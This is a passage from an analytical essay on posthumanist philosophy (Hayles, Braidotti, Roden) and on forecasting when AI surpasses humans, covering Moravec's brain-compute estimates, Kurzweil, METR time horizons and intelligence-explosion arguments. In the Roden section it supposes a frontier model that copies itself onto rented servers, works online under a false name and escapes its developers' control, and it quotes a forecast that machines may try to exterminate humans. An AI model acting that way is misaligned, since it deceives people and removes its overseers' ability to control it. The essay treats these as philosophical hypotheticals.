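Hayles later separated cognition from consciousness. In her interview in *When We Became Posthuman* (Damiani, 2025), she points out that people sit in chairs and lift forks without thinking about how, and says that this nonconscious processing is faster than consciousness and can use information too noisy for consciousness to handle. She concludes that a living thing needn't be conscious to be cognitive, and that even bacteria take in information, interpret it and act on it. In one example from her 2025 book *Bacteria to AI*, described in BSLS's review, bacteria store copies of a virus's DNA and use them to attack the virus later, a mechanism that scientists adapted to edit genes. Hayles treats gene editing as the joint work of human and bacterial cognition. The example shows that people depended on an ability they did not invent, but only the scientists worked out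 how to aim it at a chosen gene. Counting bacteria as cognitive therefore doesn't reduce humans' lead in research.

In *N. Katherine Hayles's "Bacteria to AI"* (2025), a short piece about her book, Hayles says the book's main purpose is to criticise the belief that humans dominate the planet because of their superior cognition, a belief she links to the environmental crises. She also makes one forecast. The scientist James Lovelock had hoped that intelligent machines would enlist humans to help keep the Earth cool, but Hayles thinks it far more likely that they will "try to exterminate humans as soon as possible", given how much humans have already warmed the planet. She then turns from "the risky game of prediction" to what is already known. Her account of cognition does not support the forecast, which also assumes that machines will want humans gone and be able to do without them. If anything,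 her emphasis on how much humans and machines depend on each other counts against it.

*The Posthuman* (2013), by the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, begins with people whom others have not counted as fully human. Braidotti argues that the supposedly universal "Man" of European thought was a particular kind of man, and that Europeans judged women, colonised peoples and animals inferior by that standard. Braidotti (2019) later wrote that "human" is therefore not a neutral term, because it marks who has access to power and entitlements. Farman's historical examples support this. Men barred women from politics on the grounds that women had less reason, and Europeans' image of humanity excluded Africans and Indigenous peoples, which helped to justify enslaving them.

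Some of Braidotti's other evidence is weaker. She compares a European Union subsidy of $803 per cow with a national income of $120 per person in Ethiopia. Farmers receive the subsidy, so the comparison is better evidence of which people governments favour than of the status of cows.

Terranova writes in *The (European) Posthuman Predicament* that Braidotti's book is "most definitely not" the mainstream kind, in which technology finally eclipses the human. Braidotti does make forecasts in passing. She thinks the humanities are in serious danger of disappearing from European universities this century, and she calls talk of human extinction "downright silly" when the population is approaching eight billion. A large population protects a species against local disasters but helps little against a danger that reaches everyone at once.

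Foucault's history of the disciplines, Hayles's account of cognition and Braidotti's account of exclusion would be no better or worse supported if a machine beat every human in every examination tomorrow, or if AI research stopped for fifty years. The relevant evidence includes experiments on how far thinking depends on the body, studies of animals and microbes, and historical records of who had which rights.

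Posthumanist scholars do not treat progress in AI as a victory, either. *Humanism strikes back?* (2025) warns that posthumanists could end up promoting technologies that reinvigorate humanism. But *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (2024) also faults the linguist Emily Bender, a well-known critic of such models, for judging them from too human-centred a position.

### Roden's claim about what could happen

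David Roden's speculative posthumanism concerns the altered descendants of present humans. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he presents it as a claim about what is possible, without a date or probability. He regards it as weaker than Vinge's prediction, and so more plausible, because it doesn't require machines that keep making themselves more intelligent.

1. The "Wide Human" is the worldwide system made up of people and their tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals. A thing belongs to it as long as it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes something in return. Toothbrushes and mobile phones belong.
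2. A "wide descendant" is anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by part of the Wide Human or by another wide descendant. An AI designed by an AI that people designed would qualify, with no biological link at all.
3. A wide descendant is posthuman if technical alteration has taken it out of the Wide Human, or if it descends from a being to which that happened. Roden calls this the disconnection thesis.

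Roden draws the boundary of humanity so widely because he thinks technology already helps to make humans what they are. Dairy farmers changed their descendants' bodies, because genes for digesting milk in adulthood became an advantage in societies that had milk. People can calculate with very large numbers only because they learn written numerals and routines such as long division. Roden therefore reasons that posthumans would emerge from the whole system of people and technology, and that biological humans might play only a small part.

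Because he defines posthumans by their independence, he also doesn't have to name an essential human trait that they would lack. He compares disconnection to the way a new species splits off from an old one when the two populations stop interbreeding. In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he adds that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is.

Roden stipulates that only agents can disconnect from the Wide Human. Otherwise, the definition might include a discarded phone, since it no longer serves anyone. He counts any system that maintains itself as an agent, even if it has no language, conscience or sense of self. An agent's "functional autonomy" is its capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy and a new skill increases it.

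Roden also argues that nobody can know in advance what posthumans would be like. Many different technologies might produce a disconnection, and the only sure way to show that an untried technology is feasible is to build a working model. He then supposes that disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could work out the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. If so, the morally important features of posthumans would be unpredictable until some posthumans existed. People could then learn from the first case to predict others like it.

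The supposition about emergence is the weak point. Unprecedented events can sometimes be predicted. Physicists, for example, had good reason to expect the first atomic bomb to explode. Roden's historical example is that no one in the nineteenth century could have foreseen modern computing from George Boole and Gottlob Frege's work on formal logic. This shows that the distant consequences of early research are hard to foresee, but it is less relevant to a nearly finished machine, because engineers can test its parts and watch what it does.

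Roden's extreme case is the "hyperplastic", an agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure and keep that ability. People explain one another by beliefs and desires. If nobody can infer such states from the physical facts, a hyperplastic could never tell which beliefs a change to itself would create or delete, so it would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire. Humans would then be unable to interpret it. Roden concedes that a significant degree of hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like this one. He offers the case as a warning that human ideas of agency may be parochial, and it gives some reason to think so.

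### Is a frontier AI model disconnected?

The most capable AI models, which run in companies' data centres, are wide descendants because people and their machines made them. They are still part of the Wide Human because people build their chips, keep the power on and pay for their answers. Roden reached the same conclusion about the AI of 2013 for much the same reason, which had nothing to do with intelligence. Even a model that proved theorems beyond any mathematician would be part of the Wide Human if it still depended on people in these ways.

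Now suppose the model copied itself onto rented servers and paid the rent by working online under a false name. Its developers would have lost control of it, and it might have acquired purposes that no human set, the condition Roden emphasised in 2018. But it would still need the electricity grid, the chip factories and its customers. Roden allows that disconnection can happen by degrees, and this would be a small disconnection. A complete one would require machines that could obtain materials, repair themselves and reproduce without people.

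Even that case could be hard to judge. The power stations and factories that the machines ran would have begun as parts of the Wide Human, so an observer would have to decide whether the machines had left the system or had taken it over and excluded the people from it. Roden admits in the 2018 paper that his thesis contains no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred.

Disconnection is therefore different from humans losing cognitive primacy. Butler's machines rule over people but need people to repair them, so on Roden's definition they never become posthuman. Simple machines that could survive and multiply on their own might disconnect without outthinking humans. Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to disconnect, but he doesn't rule it out.

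### Objections to Roden

Roden's book *Posthuman Life* (2014) develops the thesis at length. It received a largely favourable review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, but the reviewer objects that Roden says too little about the difference between agents and moral agents, since posthumans might pursue goals very effectively without being able to recognise an obligation. The reviewer also finds that where Roden does discuss morality, he relies on a view derived from Kant, which stresses reflection and neglects motivation and emotion.

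Roden can accept the distinction, since his minimal idea of agency deliberately leaves morality out. In the 2018 paper he also criticises philosophers who assume that any posthuman agent would be a person bound by shared norms. But this answers only the charge of confusion. People living beside a disconnected machine would urgently want to know whether it could keep a promise, and they couldn't tell that from its functional autonomy.

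The reviewer is also surprised by how optimistically the book ends, after so much discussion of how strange and uncontrollable posthumans might be. Roden is optimistic because he thinks people have a duty to assess what their technology may produce. He argues that they cannot assess posthumans before any exist, so they have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them. In a 2011 abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he went further and derived "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration", arguing that precaution is justified only where people know the worst case, and that they cannot know it for posthumans.

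That argument fails because Roden's own 2013 essay lists the very rapid extinction of all humans as a possible outcome. Knowing this gives people a reason for caution, even if they can't describe the beings that would cause the extinction. The essay's conclusion is more modest: trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution. Roden points out that a ban on everything uncertain would forbid almost any decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A sensible precautionary rule therefore needs evidence of danger, and he thinks this evidence will appear only when a disconnection is close. But this reasoning supports continuing only until the danger becomes visible.

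His definition may provide some of the warning that he says will be missing. Investigators can test whether a machine can copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without help, even if they don't know what it would be like to be that machine.

### Using the philosophers in a forecast

People easily confuse these theories with predictions. Roden calls it an "egregious mistake" to confuse his view with transhumanism, which recommends enhancing human abilities. A similar mistake would be to argue that humans have already become posthuman, that posthumans are humanity's successors, and that succession has therefore begun. The first premise is true only in Hayles's sense of "posthuman", which includes a person using a computer terminal, while the second premise needs something like Vinge's sense. A sceptic could make the same mistake by arguing that humans were never at the centre and so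 have no primacy to lose. Braidotti's history of exclusion is a good reason to distrust the word "Man", but it is not evidence that machines will stay worse than people at mathematics.

These philosophers do give forecasters a reason to doubt that all minds belong on a single scale with humans at the top. Roden speaks of the "alteration" of humans rather than their "enhancement" because he doesn't want to assume a common measure of human and posthuman abilities. He imagines descendants who share a rich form of thinking without words. They might gain abilities for which humans have no concept, and lose the ability to hold beliefs that can be stated in a sentence. It would be hard to say whether they were more or less intelligent than people. Hayles makes a related point with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as it appears to a species, given its senses and abilities.

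Forecasters who predict that AI will be "more intelligent than humans" have to say which tasks they mean and how much each one counts, because present AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. Even if nobody can rank a machine against humans overall, it could still beat them at the tasks that bring money or military strength.

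## Can the date of machine superiority be read from trends?

Moravec, from whom Vinge and Minsky both borrowed, predicted the date from the falling price of computers. He estimated how much computing a brain does, worked out when a cheap machine would do as much, and expected machines with human abilities at about that time. Ray Kurzweil extended similar reasoning to technology as a whole. Forecasters can now extrapolate measurements of what AI systems do instead of inferring ability from hardware.

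### Moravec's calculation

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose the retina because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

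In 1998, AI researchers had machines that ran at about 500 MIPS. Computing power had to grow 200,000-fold, or between 17 and 18 doublings, to match the estimate for the brain. It had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At the faster pace, computers would match the estimate around 2016, and at the slower pace, about 2024. Moravec himself forecast that the hardware would be available in machines costing about $1,000 in the 2020s.

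Moravec could have scaled by neuron count instead of volume. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would make his estimate a hundred times smaller. But at one doubling every 18 months, a factor of 100 moves the date by just ten years. When a forecast relies on an exponential trend, even large errors in the target have little effect on the date, as long as the growth rate is right.

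Moravec checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if the retina calculation had produced an estimate ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

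Later work supports Moravec's figure better than this check does. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. Moravec's figure is within a factor of ten of the first number. The second number is a million times higher than the first because the upper end is so uncertain.

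The forecast of speed also came true. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, roughly what $1,000 was worth in 1998. It can do about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, though these are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, since the card is fast only when it can do thousands of similar operations side by side. The card has far less memory than Moravec forecast. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, a total of 100 million megabytes, and expected computers to keep about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The card has 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of his total for the brain.

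### How the estimate changed

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave a candid account of his earlier forecasts.

| Time of forecast | Operations a second for a brain | Where the power would be available, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1970s | 10¹² | A purpose-built machine in about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories spent |
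| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

The first two dates depended on money that never came, so they are not much of a test. In the last revision, Moravec made the target ten times larger and the budget ten times smaller, yet the date hardly moved. His explanation is that the cost of computing had begun to fall faster in the 1990s. His data on 150 computers support this, which weakens the suspicion that he had settled on the date first.

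None of this shows that anyone would know how to program the hardware. Moravec thought programs would follow because, in his experience, AI improved about as fast as researchers' computers did. From 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS, barely the power of an insect by his reckoning. After 1990 their machines doubled in power every year, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vans across the country. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held the more common view that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

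Later events mostly favour Moravec. He would have expected OpenAI's long record of better results from larger computers, on which Pachocki relies. He also foresaw that companies would train programs on big central machines and then copy the results into small ones. But he guessed that the big machines might have 1,000 times the power of the small ones. By 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they had about a million times the power that Moravec attributed to a brain. Home computers reached his estimate of the brain's power when he predicted, but producing the software took far more powerful hardware.

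### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil called his version the law of accelerating returns. He argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. In his account, any one technology, such as the vacuum tube, eventually reaches its limits, but by then another has taken over, and the combined curve keeps rising at an increasing rate. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil concluded that true artificial intelligence and human immortality would arrive within a few decades, and a technological singularity within the century.

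In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045. He estimated that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and ten billion brains perform 10²⁶, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. He assumed that people would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times as much, and concluded that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. His multiplication is correct, but like Minsky he treated a number of operations as an amount of intelligence.

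The physicist Theodore Modis had collected lists of historical milestones that Kurzweil plotted as evidence for the law. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis objected that such data points depend heavily on who chooses them. People also know recent history in more detail than ancient history, so in almost any list of important events compiled today, the events will seem to come faster towards the present. These problems badly weaken the chart of milestones, but they affect the charts of computing power per dollar much less, because those use prices and speeds that anyone can look up.

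Modis also argued that real-world growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Kurzweil accepted this for single technologies but denied it for the whole sequence of them. Modis is surely right that nothing grows exponentially forever, but this doesn't help much with dates. Moravec recounts that engineers in the mid-1970s wrote many articles explaining why chips were about to stop improving, and that similar articles appeared in 1996. Both times the problems were real, but the industry found ways around them. Processor clock speeds, however, did level off in the mid-2000s, and later gains came mainly from doing more operations in parallel. A forecast for the 2020s would have been roughly right if it extrapolated operations per dollar but badly wrong if it extrapolated clock speed, and it was hard to know in advance which curve to trust.

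In a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed that better hardware would lead to human-level software. They argued that such software would require a deep scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought, and that progress toward this understanding slows because each advance reveals more detail to explain. They called this the complexity brake. Kurzweil replied that the genome contains too little information to specify a hopelessly complicated brain, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. Moravec had made the same point in 1998, noting that a genome of a few billion bits cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one.

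That reply is weak, because a short recipe can produce something that is very hard to understand. But the dispute matters much less now, since both sides assumed that researchers would reach human-level AI by studying the brain. Kurzweil expected them to have reverse-engineered it by 2029. Neuroscientists are still far from that, as Allen and Greaves predicted, but AI developers didn't need to reverse-engineer the brain to build systems that write programs and prove theorems.

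Rennie says that when experts point to an unsolved problem, Kurzweil answers that accelerating technology will solve it, and that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to refute. A law that can be defended against every objection in this way fails the fifth of the tests above. But Kurzweil has made at least one prediction that could clearly fail. He bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by 2029.

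### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizons measure ability directly. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to carry out a set of self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve for each agent:

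log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

Here *a* is higher for more capable agents, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

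METR's first analysis, published in March 2025, covered models released since 2019 and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

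The rate of growth is much better established than any single horizon. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that could make the doubling time itself wrong.

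METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in the same way for tasks longer than the present ones, which stop at about 30 hours.

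### An index without units

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, it uses item-response theory, a set of methods used in educational testing to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Epoch applies these methods to many AI benchmarks at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both of their tests.

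However, a point on the index has no meaning outside it. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores in November 2026. Such scores are useful for judging whether progress is speeding up, but no score marks the level of a skilled human, so nobody can use the index alone to date when machines pass people.

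Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures, but said these measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models in them by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts). Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

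### Working out a date

If METR's trend continues, the time until the horizon reaches a given target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(target ÷ present horizon). From a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, it would take 2.6 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours and 6.2 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
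|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | about 9.5 months, September 2027 | about 18 months, mid-2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | about 22 months, autumn 2028 | about 43 months, mid-2030 |

If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates in the faster column move by only about four months, whereas using the older doubling time nearly doubles the wait. The dates therefore depend almost entirely on whether the rate continues, as with Moravec's estimate for the brain.

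There are arguments for both slower and faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. Modis's general argument for levelling off lacks a specific reason like this. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Growth could also speed up if AI is accelerating AI research, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) believe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

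METR's own record suggests humility about both possibilities. Its original trend put the one-month horizon in 2030, nearly three years later than the fast column above. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to the original guess. (Going from 12 hours to 27 in about nine months would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, but METR had changed the tasks in between, and the confidence interval for the first figure ran from 5 hours to 66.)

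Forecasters can't determine the date by fitting a more elaborate curve. METR tried a straight line and a hyperbola on the early data, and an exponential fitted far better. It rejected an S-curve because there was no sign of a slowdown, and because tiny differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. Kwa gives the example of an influential forecasting model that assumes each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before by some factor. There is little data on this factor, yet changing it can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

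Waiting until September 2027 may not show which trend is right either. The horizon would then be 167 hours on the fast trend and about 70 on the slow one. These differ by a factor of 2.4, barely more than the possible systematic error in the horizons. To measure horizons that long, METR would also need tasks several times longer than those it has now.

### What a year-long horizon would mean

An AI agent with a horizon of a working year would still fail half the time at tasks of that length, and some work is worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its present tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to be shorter but to follow a similar trend.

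It also becomes unclear what "a year of work" means. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide the problems among themselves. Its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or with no feedback, and the tests don't show which.

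Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew at similar rates in many areas, but Kwa reports that those for screen use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both kinds of work improved at the same rate, screen use would lag by 19 to 24 months at the fast pace and by three to four years at the slow one. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. These differences fit Moravec's comparison of AI progress to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

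The largest omission is work that a computer cannot grade. METR's November study included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

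METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI will soon replace much of the workforce, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who repost the chart often read it that way. METR's tasks are closer to the work of a new contractor than to that of someone who knows the project, and agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

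Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Extending METR's chart with scores from Epoch's index gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

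Part of that gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models the two companies were using. When Naam compares like with like, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Critics of the essay also replied that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of both companies. But the choice of index alone can't explain a thirtyfold difference, and METR's results on messy tasks also suggest a gap. At the fast pace, a thirtyfold gap would take about a year and a half to close, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, ordinary research work will fall further behind the dates in the table, although four months is a very short period to extrapolate from.

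## Would self-improving machines leave human intelligence far behind?

If machines took over AI research, their progress could feed on itself and leave the old trends behind. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With one unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
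2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is a better designer than the people who built it.
3. It can therefore improve on the best machine that people have designed, which is itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and can repeat the step.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

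These steps are not enough to establish the conclusion, because each machine in a series can be better than the last while the total improvement stays small. If the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half as large as the one before, the total is about 21%. Good also assumes that the first machine surpasses human intelligence before it designs anything.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers starts with a machine of ordinary human intelligence, which he calls AI. He argues that AI will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

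The move to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The gains would compound instead of shrinking, and 73 generations would produce a thousandfold increase. The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes. At one a year, 73 generations would take the rest of this century, and at one a month, about six years.

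Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. In Bostrom's worked example, recalcitrance halves whenever the machine's intelligence doubles, and people supply a constant effort that alone would double its intelligence every 18 months. The machine adds effort in proportion to its intelligence. From the point when its effort matches the people's, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. If recalcitrance stayed constant, growth would only be exponential, and possibly slow.

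### Thorstad's doubts

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that an intelligence explosion will soon make machines far more intelligent than humans and cause a break in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the growth that Chalmers and Bostrom expect afterwards, and argues that both restate this assumption instead of supporting it.

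Chalmers writes that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%, which restates the proportionality thesis. His evidence is that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy ideas were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

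Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts three of them as plausible ways to improve a machine (refining a brain emulation, adding training data and using better hardware), but sees no reason to think they would make it superintelligent. The other two are that a single clever piece of programming might be enough, and that a machine might improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad fairly objects that these only restate the hope that machines will improve quickly. Bostrom's historical evidence doesn't support them either. He supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, but a doubling of hardware capacity took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

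Thorstad has five reasons of his own for doubting rapid growth:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time disappears and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
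4. Growth runs into finite resources and the laws of physics. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms across.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks.

Physical limits will eventually stop machine intelligence from growing, but not necessarily near the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power.

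The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 gives odds of about a hundred to one. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, which appeared the following year, is one. But equal steps on that scale may not be equally difficult either. The question of whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially has no answer without a reason to prefer one scale.

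### Three replies

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output over some twelve thousand years and found that the growth rate tended to rise with the size of the economy. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the model's median date was 2047. Commenting on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader argued that it is not extraordinary to expect such a long-lived pattern to continue roughly as before.

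Thorstad's paper contains a good counterexample, a hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960. The curve implied an infinite population in 2026, and their paper's title gave the date as Friday 13 November. That day passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which produced more food, which in turn produced more people. Extra food stopped leading to more people when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines could restore this feedback, because a company that earns more can run more of them. Roodman's curve therefore makes acceleration unsurprising if machines can do research, but it doesn't show that they can.

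The same reader also argued that the best case for an explosion avoids the word "intelligence". Developers can run as many copies of a trained AI system as their chips allow, so copies of a system no cleverer than a good human researcher could together do far more research than all human researchers combined. Thorstad's objections about measuring intelligence don't apply to this version. But a million copies of one mind would tend to have the same ideas, and many would duplicate each other's work.

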